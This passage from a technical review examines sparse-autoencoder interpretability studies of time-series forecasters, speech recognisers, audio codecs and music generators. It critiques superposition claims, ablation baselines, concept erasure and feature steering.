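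Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble manifolds from the features of trained SAEs. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked poorly, because features that cover distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. They got better results by grouping features that fire together more or less often than their individual frequencies would explain. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had labelled in advance, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard it as a workaround, because features that take part in several concepts blur the groups.

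So tiling is not unique to images, and the SAE is at least partly responsible for it in both kinds of model. The two kinds may still need different remedies. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues suspect that their blocks would fit language and video poorly, and they expect concepts with a temporal or hierarchical structure to need a different basic unit.

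## Whether models store more features than they have dimensions: forecasting models

Researchers give a sparse autoencoder (SAE) more features than the layer has dimensions because they expect superposition, where the layer itself stores more features than it has dimensions. But a large dictionary can also help without superposition, by dividing a single concept with a curved representation into finer pieces. Good results from a large dictionary are therefore weak evidence of superposition. Forecasting models are a useful test case because very simple models predict many standard series about as well as transformers do, so these series may not contain more features than a layer has dimensions.

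### What superposition predicts

Suppose a layer with 32 dimensions stores 96 features, all equally common and equally useful. An SAE with a dictionary of 16 entries has room for a sixth of them, and one with 128 entries has room for all. If researchers replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the forecasts should be much worse with the smaller dictionary. If the layer stores only 10 features, 16 entries are enough, and the larger dictionary should not improve the forecasts.

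The test is much less sensitive when features are rare. If a feature matters in one input in 1,000 and losing it doubles the forecasting error on those inputs, the average error rises by only about 0.1%. Rare features are also the ones that a model can store in overlapping directions with the least loss of accuracy, so average error is an insensitive measure of superposition.

Researchers often also predict that changing a single feature should change the output. This should happen if the SAE has found features the model uses, even in a layer where every feature has its own neuron. A weak effect is therefore a reason to doubt the features, but it is little evidence about how many the layer stores.

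### A null result on PatchTST

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, ran both tests on PatchTST, a transformer that cuts each series into overlapping patches of 16 values. The tests used single-layer models on eight standard benchmarks, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. Each model took 336 time steps as input and predicted the next 96, 192, 336 or 720, giving 32 combinations of benchmark and forecast length.

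Yıldırım trained SAEs on the feed-forward network, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. Its inner layer had between 32 and 256 dimensions, twice as many as the rest of the model. The SAEs had 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many features as the inner layer had dimensions, and used ReLU and an L1 penalty.

The largest dictionary reconstructed the activations more accurately than the smallest in every setting, but the forecasting error differed by only 0.214% on average between the two. Yıldırım then multiplied the strengths of the ten most active features by five. This changed the forecasts by about 0.031 standard deviations of the series on average, and never by more than 0.061.

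These results matter only if the feed-forward network contributes to the forecasts, and it usually does. Setting its inner layer to zero raised the error in 28 of the 32 settings, by a median of 6.8%. The most convincing case is electricity use at the shortest horizon, where removing the inner layer raised the error by 131%. Replacing it with the reconstruction from the half-size dictionary raised the error by only 3.3%, so 128 features, with two or three active at a time, could replace this model's 256 neurons with little loss of accuracy. With the largest dictionary, the increase was 2.9%.

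### The link to linear forecasters

In 2023 Zeng and colleagues found that DLinear, a model with a single linear layer, matched or beat many transformers on these benchmarks. FITS, which applies one linear layer to the frequencies in a series, later matched PatchTST with as few as 10,000 parameters. Yıldırım offers an explanation based on the transformer's internal representations. If the series contain fewer useful features than the model has dimensions, the features don't need to overlap. Much of the transformer's capacity then goes unused, and a simpler model can capture the same features.

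But a layer can have few features and still compute things that no linear model can. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, trained linear probes before and after each part of PatchTST's first layer to sort patches into four classes by properties such as volatility, the variance of a patch's 16 values. A linear step cannot compute variance because it involves squares. Before the layer, the probes' accuracy on three such properties was 28–55%, where chance is 25%. On average, attention then added 6 percentage points and the feed-forward network added another 20.

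So PatchTST does build nonlinear properties, but it's less clear that it needs them. Kim and Kim found that removing the feed-forward network from trained models raised the error by 35%, but this kind of test can exaggerate a component's importance. Removing attention from trained models raised the error by 14%, while models trained without attention came within 2% of the full model. They did not train a version without the feed-forward network. They also tried to erase single properties, but this removed between 33% and 94% of the dimensions, and the result was inconclusive.

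### How far the null result reaches

The models were very small, and most used only 16 numbers per position outside the feed-forward network. Yıldırım puts the remaining gap to the published three-layer PatchTST at about 2% and thinks superposition is unlikely to matter only in that gap. However, the gap is 5–16% on the traffic data and on one set of readings from electricity transformers.

Yıldırım examined only the inner layer of the feed-forward network and argues that this makes the result more informative, because that layer is the widest part of the model and superposition should be weakest there. This seems to make the result less informative, since we would expect to find no superposition in the widest layer whether or not the narrower layers have it. A stronger test would look for superposition in the 16 numbers that carry everything from one part of the model to the next.

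The paper's abstract also describes large parts of the big dictionaries as inactive, but this is true only for traffic at the three longer horizons, where 55–66% of features never fired. In the other 29 settings, at most 7% of features were inactive. Even on traffic, at least 260 features were active in a layer with 192 dimensions, so a simple count would suggest superposition in every setting. Yıldırım argues that these features help with reconstruction but not with forecasting. The results fit that explanation, and tiling could also produce these features.

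Dead features are uncertain evidence because they depend on the SAE's design. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) attributes them partly to using the same ReLU for every feature. On a weather model, an SAE with a learned curve for each feature kept 95.2% of its dictionary alive.

The L1 penalty may also have kept dictionaries of any size from capturing weak features. At the setting Yıldırım used, the largest dictionaries had only 1 to 10 features active per patch. With a weaker penalty, the number rose to between 60 and 176. Yıldırım takes this as evidence that the SAE was working properly, but reports forecasting errors only for the stronger penalty.

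In half of the settings, those using the electricity-transformer data, no dictionary could have changed the error much, because removing the whole inner layer raised it by at most 8.3%, and in one case by only 0.2%. The test was therefore unlikely to find a difference in these settings.

The evidence supports the paper's title, at least for one layer, by showing that a small forecaster can do well on these benchmarks without detectable superposition. It is weak evidence about larger forecasters or series with many rare but important patterns.

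### Ablations in Chronos-T5

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, studied Chronos-T5-Large, a time-series foundation model with 710 million parameters. It was trained on many kinds of series and can be used on new ones without further training. The model turns each value of a series into one of 4,096 symbols, much as a language model turns text into word pieces. An encoder of 24 blocks reads the past, and a decoder of 24 blocks generates the forecast. Mishra trained TopK SAEs at three places in the encoder and three in the decoder. Each SAE has 8,192 features for the model's 1,024 dimensions, with 64 features active at a time.

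Mishra then removed features one at a time at the encoder sites and measured the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted distribution with the value that occurred. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single number, the score equals the absolute error. All 392 removals made the forecast worse. Mishra also removed features cumulatively, starting with one.

| Encoder block | Features tested | Mean rise in CRPS | Median | Largest | Standard deviation | CRPS as more features are removed |
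| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 | 7.05 (one) to 21.54 (64) |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 | 2.61 (one) to 25.32 (64) |
| 23 | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 | 3.62 (one) to 2.73 (64) |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 | 3.59 (one) to 3.58 (200) |

To label features, Mishra correlated their activity with known properties of artificial series, such as trends and sudden shifts in level. Upward shifts were the most common label in block 11, at just under half, while block 23 had the widest range of labels. Mishra concludes that the middle of the encoder detects abrupt changes and is the bottleneck for forecasting, while the last block is richer in meaning but matters less for forecasting.

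The labels only weakly support this. Across all six sites, 82.8% of the features have no label. In the encoder, the share of features with a label (5%, 26% and 60%) is almost the same as the share that is active (5%, 23% and 54%), so the last block may seem richer only because more of its dictionary is in use. Block 11 has 1,024 features labelled as upward shifts and fewer than ten labelled as downward shifts, which would be odd for a general detector of change.

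Mishra used only one dictionary size, and so did not test whether a larger dictionary would uncover more features. The shares of active features correspond to about 390 features in block 5, 1,900 in block 11 and 4,400 in block 23. Block 5 therefore has far fewer active features than its 1,024 dimensions. Blocks 11 and 23 have more active features than dimensions, but tiling could account for that.

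### The cost of substituting the reconstruction

The ablations have a more basic problem, which Mishra does not discuss. To remove a feature, Mishra sets its strength to zero, decodes the remaining features and replaces the original activation with the result. This also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Mishra then compares the error with that of the original model, so the difference includes the effects of both removals.

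Let L(x) be the forecasting error with the original activation x, and L(x̂) the error with the full reconstruction. Removing feature j, with strength zⱼ and direction dⱼ, gives L(x̂ − zⱼdⱼ). The reported effect is then the sum of two parts:

L(x̂ − zⱼdⱼ) − L(x) = [L(x̂) − L(x)] + [L(x̂ − zⱼdⱼ) − L(x̂)]

The first bracket is the cost of using the SAE at all, and it is the same for every feature. Only the second is about feature j. Suppose the original model has an error of 1.2 and substituting the full reconstruction raises it to 3.6:

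| What the researcher removes | Error | Rise over the original model | Rise over the full reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feature | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| A feature that never fires | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| A useful feature | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| A harmful feature | 3.5 | 2.3 | −0.1 |

Every ablation appears to do damage when the result is compared with the original model, even if the removed feature never fires. Comparing with the full reconstruction instead gives the correct effect of each ablation.

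Mishra does not report the error with the full reconstruction, so we can only infer from the published numbers whether this happened in Chronos. The larger run on block 23 fits this explanation closely. All 200 features appear to have nearly the same effect, about 2.37, which would be very unlikely if each had a separate function. The error was 3.59 with one feature removed and 3.58 with 200 removed. Subtracting 2.37 from 3.59 gives an original error of about 1.2, so removing all 200 features together raised the error no more than removing one. If the features were redundant, removing any one of them would have little effect, while removing them all would raise the error substantially.

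The starting errors also fit this explanation. With one feature removed, the error is 7.05 in block 5, 2.61 in block 11 and 3.62 in block 23, for the same model and data. The first feature removed may matter more in some blocks, but the SAEs may also differ in quality. It would not be surprising if substituting SAE reconstructions added a large error, since even a near-perfect reconstruction could make the robot policy OpenVLA fail every attempt.

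It would also change how to interpret the improvement in block 23, where the error fell from 3.62 to 2.73 as more features were removed. Mishra suggests that some features are useful for other kinds of data and make forecasts worse on this data. Removing features may instead have reduced the error that the SAE added, while still leaving the forecasts worse than the original model's.

A constant increase in error can't explain the extreme values. The largest effect of removing one feature in block 11 is 38.61, but the error with 64 features removed is only 25.32. Mishra used the same ranking to choose features for both tests, so the 64 probably included the feature with the largest effect. Either removing the other features reversed much of the damage, or the measurements are very noisy. The runs on block 23 suggest noise. The smaller run used 256 stretches of data with four sampled forecasts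 each and gave a standard deviation of 2.07. The larger run had eight times as many forecasts, which would normally cut random variation by a factor of about three, but the standard deviation fell to 0.03. Mishra tested blocks 5 and 11 only at the smaller size, so the tests that found long tails of apparently critical features there need repeating.

The cumulative results for blocks 5 and 11 are better evidence, because the error from substitution is included whether one feature is removed or 64. Removing 64 features instead of one tripled the error in block 5 and raised it almost tenfold in block 11, so the forecast depends on information these features carry together. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much of the increase is specific to these features.

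Removing whole layers gives another reason to doubt a bottleneck in the middle. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, removed the contributions of entire layers from five forecasters, including the original Chronos. The first and last layers mattered most, and the middle ones least. This does not directly contradict Mishra, because a layer may add little to activations that still carry all the information the model has gathered so far.

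One of Yıldırım's tests has the same gap, because the shift of 0.031 is measured between the amplified forecasts and those of the original model. This probably biases the result against the paper's conclusion, since the error from the substitution makes the features look more influential than they are.

### Ablations with the right comparison

Studies of other forecasters avoid this problem in two ways. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) added the reconstruction error back before changing a feature, as Stevens and colleagues did for images. They studied GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, using a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature fired on tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Strengthening or weakening this feature made storms in the forecast stronger or weaker.

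This is much better evidence that the model uses a feature. But the poor score for neurons doesn't prove superposition, because a model with more dimensions than features can still spread a concept over many neurons.

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, instead compared each ablation with the full reconstruction. Their SAE for PatchTST has some features that all variables share and others reserved for a single variable. They picked features that tracked a visible property of the series, such as its slope, and paired each with a feature that fired about as often but tracked the property less well. Removing the chosen shared features changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their partners. For the single-variable features, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 3.0. Liu and Xie did not match the pairs by how strongly they fired, so some of the difference may come from removing stronger features.

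A ratio of two is compatible with Yıldırım's small effects, because both features in a pair may matter little. The SAEs also differ greatly. Liu and Xie's had 2,048 features, with about 190 to 310 active at each patch. That is hardly a compact description of a patch, which contains only 16 values, although attention also brings in information from other patches.

Liu and Xie also trained SAEs on DLinear to check whether their design worked on other forecasters. The reconstructions preserved DLinear's forecasts about as well as they preserved PatchTST's. But DLinear is linear, and in experiments by Elhage and colleagues, linear networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. So an SAE with a large dictionary can evidently fit a model in which superposition is not expected.

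### Probing and steering other forecasters

Further SAE studies report readable features in large forecasters. In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) found sparse features in Chronos-2, a later member of the Chronos family, that match coherent patterns in time. They present this as an initial step. Finding features that match patterns does not establish whether the layer holds more features than dimensions.

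*TimeSAE* goes further and concludes that steering MOMENT, another foundation model, confirms the linear representation hypothesis, because strengthening a feature shifted the forecast proportionally. But almost any smooth model responds proportionally to a small enough change to its activations in any direction. The SAE also explained only 79% of the variance in the activations.

Steering can work without an SAE. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, found that trends and periodic patterns are linearly separable at particular layers, and changed forecasts by editing activations. *time2time* (2025) transplanted activations from market crashes into other series, which made the forecasts fall, while activations from calm periods made them more stable. A transplant copies the whole activation, so it cannot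 show how the model represents a crash as separate features.

One probing result resembles the interference that superposition should cause. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, trained linear probes on Chronos and MOMENT using artificial series that each had a single property, such as a trend or a shift in level. The probes could read most properties by the second layer, although frequencies and stretched time scales remained difficult. When a series combined two properties, the probes became less accurate. Overlapping directions would cause this drop, as they did for the three arrows in a plane, but so would Chronos's rescaling of every series, because adding a second pattern changes the scale of the first.

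The most careful comparison of what probes can read from a model with what the model uses in its forecasts is *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which covers nine foundation models. It generated pairs of series that had the same random noise but differed in one parameter, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation, and compared the change in each model's forecast with the change that actually followed. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and parameter, linear probes read the parameter at least 95% as well as a reference method that was given the rule behind the series. However, the forecasts typically responded too weakly to the parameter, with a median response of 0.46 on a scale where 1 matches the reference. Three models responded to a change of slope in the wrong direction.

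Yang and colleagues also calculated which edits to the activations would produce the correct response. These edits worked, and they fitted into a small number of shared directions. But when the researchers shuffled the target responses among the inputs, the edits often fitted into just as few directions. A few directions that control the forecast are therefore weak evidence that a model stores the parameter, or any other particular concept, along them.

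### A simple task or a failed tool

When a larger dictionary brings no benefit, the series may contain few features, or the SAE may have missed the ones that matter. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could train the small PatchTST on artificial series with 200 rare patterns, each followed by its own distinctive continuation. If the model forecast every continuation correctly, it would have to distinguish the patterns somewhere, and researchers could use probes to look for them in each layer. If an SAE recovered the patterns where the probes found them, but gained nothing from extra features on the standard benchmarks, that would be good evidence that the benchmarks are simple. If the SAE missed the patterns, it would be the wrong tool for this question. This could well happen, since most of the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed the great majority of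 the true directions when some were active far more often than others.

Researchers could also run a check without an SAE, by replacing the feed-forward network with the linear map that best imitates it and measuring whether the forecasts stay as accurate. If they do, the network contains no nonlinear features that matter to the benchmark. A drop in accuracy is plausible, because removing the network has a large effect on the electricity data. In that case, researchers could test several dictionary sizes on the patches where the linear replacement does worst. Rare features are most likely to show up there, because the average over all patches no longer hides them.

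The missing comparison for Chronos would take little compute. Running the model once with each full reconstruction would show how much the substitution at each site worsens the forecasts. Removing a few features that never fire would check the procedure, since this should have exactly zero effect.

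## Whether few features carry each concept: speech and music models

A concept is compact if a small set of features carries all the information about it. An SAE does not guarantee that concepts are compact, even though it allows only a few features to be active at each position.

At 20 milliseconds per position, a ten-second speech recording has 500 positions. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 25,000 activations, enough for every feature in a dictionary of 6,144 to fire four times. A speaker's accent affects the whole recording, so it could involve the entire dictionary even though few features are active at each position.

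### Recognising a concept and erasing it

Researchers can measure how few features carry a concept by keeping only the k most informative features and checking whether a classifier still recognises the concept. They can also remove those k features and check whether the classifier fails. The two tests can give very different numbers. If 100 features each hold a perfect copy of the concept, one is enough to recognise it, but erasing it means removing all 100.

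A concept can also be spread over features that are almost useless on their own. If each feature's average strength differs between two accents by 0.1 standard deviations, and the features vary independently, a classifier that combines n of them is right with probability Φ(0.05√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Features combined | 1 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
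| Accuracy | 52% | 69% | 84% | 99% |

Nobody would call any of these an accent feature, yet 2,000 of them identify the accent almost perfectly.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, ran both tests on two speech models. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Meta trained HuBERT on speech without transcripts by having it predict hidden stretches. Aparin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on each of the 12 encoder layers of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base. Each SAE had 6,144 features for 768 dimensions, with an average of 50 active per position. The training data was about 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and the rest other sounds.

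The researchers tested four properties of a recording: the speaker's gender, whether the speech was clean or noisy, and which of five accents and five emotions it had. They ranked features by how far apart the classes' averages were relative to the spread within each class. Then they masked some features, decoded the rest, and trained a classifier on the rebuilt activations. About 10 to 150 features captured most of the information for the two-way tasks, compared with 500 to 3,000 for the five-way tasks. Erasing an accent took about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary.

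The gap was widest for vowels. Using recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet, Aparin and colleagues removed features in order of how well they distinguished "A" from the other vowels, and retrained the classifier after each removal. Removing 1,152 features (19%) almost completely erased "A", while the classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% were removed. But in the reverse test, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel.

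This is probably because many features are each partly informative about the vowel. Duplicate features can't explain it, since only 219 features in the last layer of HuBERT fired at nearly the same times as another feature in the same SAE.

The figure of 1,152 also depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, the classifier could no longer detect "A" after only 160 to 400 features were removed. Aparin and colleagues prefer the result without the penalty, because a restricted classifier may miss information that is still there. However, they had more features than training recordings, and a linear classifier can then usually fit any set of labels, even random ones. They also report that the classifier without the penalty was numerically unstable. Recordings from many more speakers would give a more reliable count.

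### The comparison with text

Aparin and colleagues conclude that speech concepts are spread across far more features than text concepts. They say that removing tens of features can erase gender or occupation in text, citing *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* by Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024). That study tried to make two Gemma language models fail multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and was not about gender or occupation.

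Farrell and colleagues found that 10 to 20 features were enough to remove a significant share of the correct answers, but only if they set the features to large negative values. Setting features to zero, as in the speech experiments, was ineffective. In one example, the model still chose the correct answer with over 99% probability when a relevant feature was set to zero, but chose a wrong answer with over 99% probability when the feature was set to about −20. They did not train a new classifier to test whether the edited activations still contained the knowledge, and they note that it remains in the model's weights.

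*SAEBench* (2025) includes a text benchmark involving gender and profession, which grew out of the tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). Researchers train a classifier on texts in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so that it learns to use gender as a clue to profession. They then remove the 10 or 20 features most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. They don't retrain the classifier, so it can't learn to detect gender from the remaining features. Aparin and colleagues did retrain theirs, which makes erasure much harder.

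The benchmark has other problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that when 500 features were removed, the benchmark's score fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using the benchmark.

Recognition is easier to compare between speech and text models than erasure. On one Gemma SAE, Chanin reports that classifiers using one feature averaged 76% accuracy across 113 text datasets, and those using five averaged 80%. One or two features were enough to recognize a vowel, so these results don't suggest that speech models need more features per concept than text models. However, the speech test was easy because it used isolated letters from five speakers. A fair comparison of erasure would zero features in both kinds of model, retrain the same classifier after each removal, and use similar numbers of examples.

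### Steering Whisper with small groups of features

Small groups of features have large effects in speech models too when the test is a change in the model's output, as it was for Gemma. Whisper sometimes produces fluent text for recordings that contain no speech. Aparin and colleagues counted a false detection whenever Whisper-small gave such a recording a "no speech" probability below 50%. They trained a classifier to predict false detections from SAE features, picked the 100 features with the largest weights, and shifted each by an amount α in the direction that made a false detection less likely.

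The table shows the share of false detections on three collections of noise and other sounds, and the percentage of words that Whisper got wrong on clean speech. The "mean-difference vector" is a simpler method that needs no SAE. It adds the difference between the average activations of correctly rejected and falsely detected recordings.

| Version | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM | Word errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
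| Original Whisper | 33% | 27% | 51% | 5.1% |
| SAE inserted, no steering | 31% | 24% | 36% | 5.2% |
| Mean-difference vector | 20% | 15% | 32% | 5.3% |
| SAE steering, α = 1 | 12% | 9% | 14% | 5.5% |
| SAE steering, α = 3 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 98.4% |

Steering at α = 1 reduced the average false-detection rate from 37% to 11% and slightly increased word errors. About a quarter of this reduction came from replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, mostly on WHAM. Aparin and colleagues say this effect needs further study. At α = 3, Whisper made almost no false detections, but it also lost nearly all its ability to transcribe speech.

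A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, June 2026), separated the recordings used to choose the settings more strictly from those used for the final test. It counted a hallucination whenever Whisper's own filter would let the text through. The filter blocks text only if the model estimates a high probability of no speech and has low confidence in the words, so the starting hallucination rates were much higher.

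Steering 25 features in the last encoder layer of Whisper-small reduced the rate from 72.6% to 14.1%. In the larger Whisper large-v3, steering ten features in each of two layers reduced it from 86.9% to 27.3%. The next table compares methods for the larger model on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises. Calm-Whisper is an earlier method that either switches off or retrains a few attention heads in the decoder.

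| Method | Hallucinations | Word errors, clean speech | Word errors, harder speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Mean-difference vector | 90.2% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| SAE steering, last layer | 30.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| SAE steering, two layers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Calm-Whisper, heads switched off | 24.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Calm-Whisper, heads retrained | 15.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

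Retraining works best on all three measures. SAE steering in the last layer is a reasonable alternative for English, but it made Chinese transcription much worse. On one Chinese test, the share of wrong characters in Whisper-small's output rose from 27% to 93%. Even without steering, inserting the SAEs raised this share to 36% on average across layers. Aparin and colleagues attribute that increase to the lack of Chinese speech in the SAEs' training data.

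The hallucination rate is also a poor measure by itself. Steering the first layer of Whisper-small brought the hallucination rate below 1%, but the word error rate on English speech rose above 100%. The word error rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.

These experiments are weaker evidence for the SAE's features than they seem. Both studies add a fixed amount to each chosen feature at every position. Since the decoder is linear, decoding the changed strengths gives

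D(z + αs) + b = x̂ + αDs

where s lists the shifts. The last term is the same vector at every position, so steering 25 features amounts to adding one fixed direction to the SAE's reconstruction. The mean-difference method also adds one fixed direction. SAE steering may have done better because a trained classifier chose its direction, not because the direction was built from features. Steering along the weights of a classifier trained on raw activations would test this.

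### Compact as a subspace

A concept spread over thousands of features may still occupy only a few dimensions of the activations. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for the main directions along which activations vary between speakers and between speech sounds. In two speech models, the two sets of directions were nearly perpendicular. Collapsing the speaker directions effectively removed information about who was speaking, even for new speakers, and made it easier to tell speech sounds apart.

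*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this to six trained models and two untrained ones. The closer the speaker and phonetic subspaces were to perpendicular, the better linear classifiers recognised speech sounds.

Researchers can also calculate which directions to remove. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a concept. The change must give every class the same average activation. With five accents, the differences between these averages span at most four dimensions. If each recording is summarised by one averaged activation, removing at most four of Whisper's 768 dimensions would be enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting accent, compared with about 2,000 SAE features.

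The two numbers differ so much because 6,144 feature directions have to overlap in a space of 768 dimensions. Many features unrelated to accent will therefore have a small component along the accent directions. Removing one feature leaves those components in place, and a retrained classifier can use them. The number of features that must be removed thus depends partly on the dictionary. Linear erasure is also a weaker standard than it may sound, because nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept afterwards, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

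### Whether the same features come back

Counting the features behind a concept is less informative if a new training run produces different features, as can also happen with text. Aparin and colleagues report that over 50% of their features are consistent across random seeds. They counted a feature as matched if some feature in the other SAE fired at largely the same positions, meaning that the positions they shared made up more than half of the positions where either fired. They report matches between seeds only for HuBERT. Dividing their counts by the 6,144 features gives these percentages:

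| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT, two seeds, speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| HuBERT, two seeds, sound events | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| HuBERT, two seeds, music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| HuBERT and Whisper, speech | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The number of matches for speech ranges from 419 in layer 1 to 4,295 in layer 10. The claim of "over 50%" therefore holds for speech only in layers 10 and 12, and for music only in layer 10. It does not hold for sound events in any of the five layers.

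These percentages may be somewhat too low, because features that never fire can't match anything. Aparin and colleagues say that at least 1,536 features fired, twice the number of dimensions. Even if only that many fired in layer 1, 27% of them would have matched.

The low agreement between HuBERT and Whisper is harder to interpret. The models learned from different data with different objectives, so they may represent different concepts. But the matching rule is also strict about timing. If two features respond to the same sound for five positions each, but one starts two positions (40 milliseconds) later, they share only three of seven positions (43%) and do not count as a match. Allowing for small delays would show how much of the disagreement comes from timing.

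### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec compresses sound into a sequence of codes and turns the codes back into sound. Speech generators often use these codes the way language models use word pieces. Aparin and colleagues dropped one codec, Meta's EnCodec, from their study because they judged its activations not sparse enough. In their SAE for EnCodec, the total number of features that ever fired, as opposed to the number active at once, was about the same as the number of dimensions. This suggests that the SAE may have done little more than change the coordinates. As with the forecasting models, the reason could be that EnCodec stores no more features than it has dimensions, or that the SAE failed to find the additional ones.

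Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) also had trouble getting a sparse code for EnCodec in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*. In their sparsest SAE, 95% of the 16,384 features were inactive at a typical position, which leaves about 820 active features to describe only 128 numbers. For another codec, WavTokenizer, 99.3% to 99.9% of features were inactive, so the difficulty does not apply to all codecs.

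Linear probes on these features still identified pitch with 75–87% accuracy among 66 classes, but timbre with only 17–46% accuracy among 20 classes. The probes could use every feature, so their success on pitch doesn't show that a few features carry it.

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (March 2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues used SAEs to study accent in four codecs. They averaged each recording's activations over time, encoded the average with an SAE, and trained a classifier on the result to tell North American from British accents. They compared its F1 score with that of a classifier trained directly on the averaged activations. When the number of active features was 5% of the number of dimensions, the SAE-based classifier scored 16 to 20 points lower for EnCodec at its middle bitrate and 3 to 10 points lower for the other three codecs.

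The comparison is uneven because EnCodec had only 7 active features (5% of its 128 dimensions), while two of the other codecs had 52. This can't be the whole explanation, because EnCodec also had 7 active features at its lowest bitrate and lost only 7 to 10 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that accent is easier to separate at low bitrates because the codec combines fewer sets of codes.

They also split the SAE's output into two parts: which features were active, and the strengths of the active features, sorted by size without recording which feature each belonged to. For Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, two codecs trained partly to imitate speech models, the identities of the active features carried most of the information about accent. For EnCodec and DAC, which mainly represent acoustic properties, the strengths carried more. With the smallest EnCodec dictionary, a classifier given only the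 identities of the active features scored 41%, the same as labeling every speaker North American.

Surprisingly, a classifier can predict a speaker's accent from a sorted list of strengths. For DAC, its score was only 3 to 5 points lower than with the original activations. However, the recordings came from 11 datasets, and if accents were unevenly distributed among them, the classifier might have relied on a dataset's loudness or background noise instead of the accent. Testing it on a dataset it wasn't trained on would help rule this out.

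Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) published a second study in September under the same main title. This time they applied the SAEs to each position separately, added a fifth codec, and used automatic classifiers to detect changes in the decoded speech. For each pair of traits, such as female and male, they picked 30 features that were more often active for the first trait and 30 that were more often active for the second. Wherever these features were active, they set the first group to −α and the second to α.

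The effect was clearest for gender. Even at α = 0, which only removes the selected features, the classifier was much less likely to label women's voices as female in all five codecs. At α = 20, it almost always labeled men's voices as female in three of them. The effects on age and accent were less consistent, and increasing α sometimes weakened or reversed them. Tens of features can therefore change how a classifier labels a voice, but nobody has shown that removing them erases gender from the activations.

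As a control, Wang and colleagues steered random features in Mimi, which had smaller effects. But their selection formula was

score = (r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂ + 100τ)

where r₁ and r₂ are a feature's firing rates for the two groups and τ is the median of r₁ + r₂. For most features, 100τ is much larger than the other terms in the denominator, so the ranking depends mainly on the absolute difference in firing rates. This favours features that fire often. Since steering changes only active features, it probably made larger edits with the selected features than with the random ones. Random features with matching firing rates would be a better control. Steering also generally increased word errors and lowered the predicted sound quality, so the selected features seem to carry more than the speaker's traits.

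### Music generators

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained TopK SAEs on two sizes of MusicGen, a model that generates music. A single position is too short for a listener to interpret, so they averaged each feature's strength over clips of around ten seconds. They kept only features that fired in 1–25% of clips.

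Very few features passed this filter, although at most 100 were active at any position. The most that passed was 2,344 of 65,536 (3.6%), in an early layer of the larger model. No SAE for the smaller model had more than 59. The other features fired in too many clips, too few, or none. A feature can be active at few positions and still fire at some point in most pieces of music. The filter may have removed useful features, because a common element such as a drum beat could easily appear in more than a quarter of clips.

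Some of the remaining features matched familiar categories, such as baroque harpsichord or taiko drums. Others matched sounds that have no established name, such as a single sustained note on any instrument.

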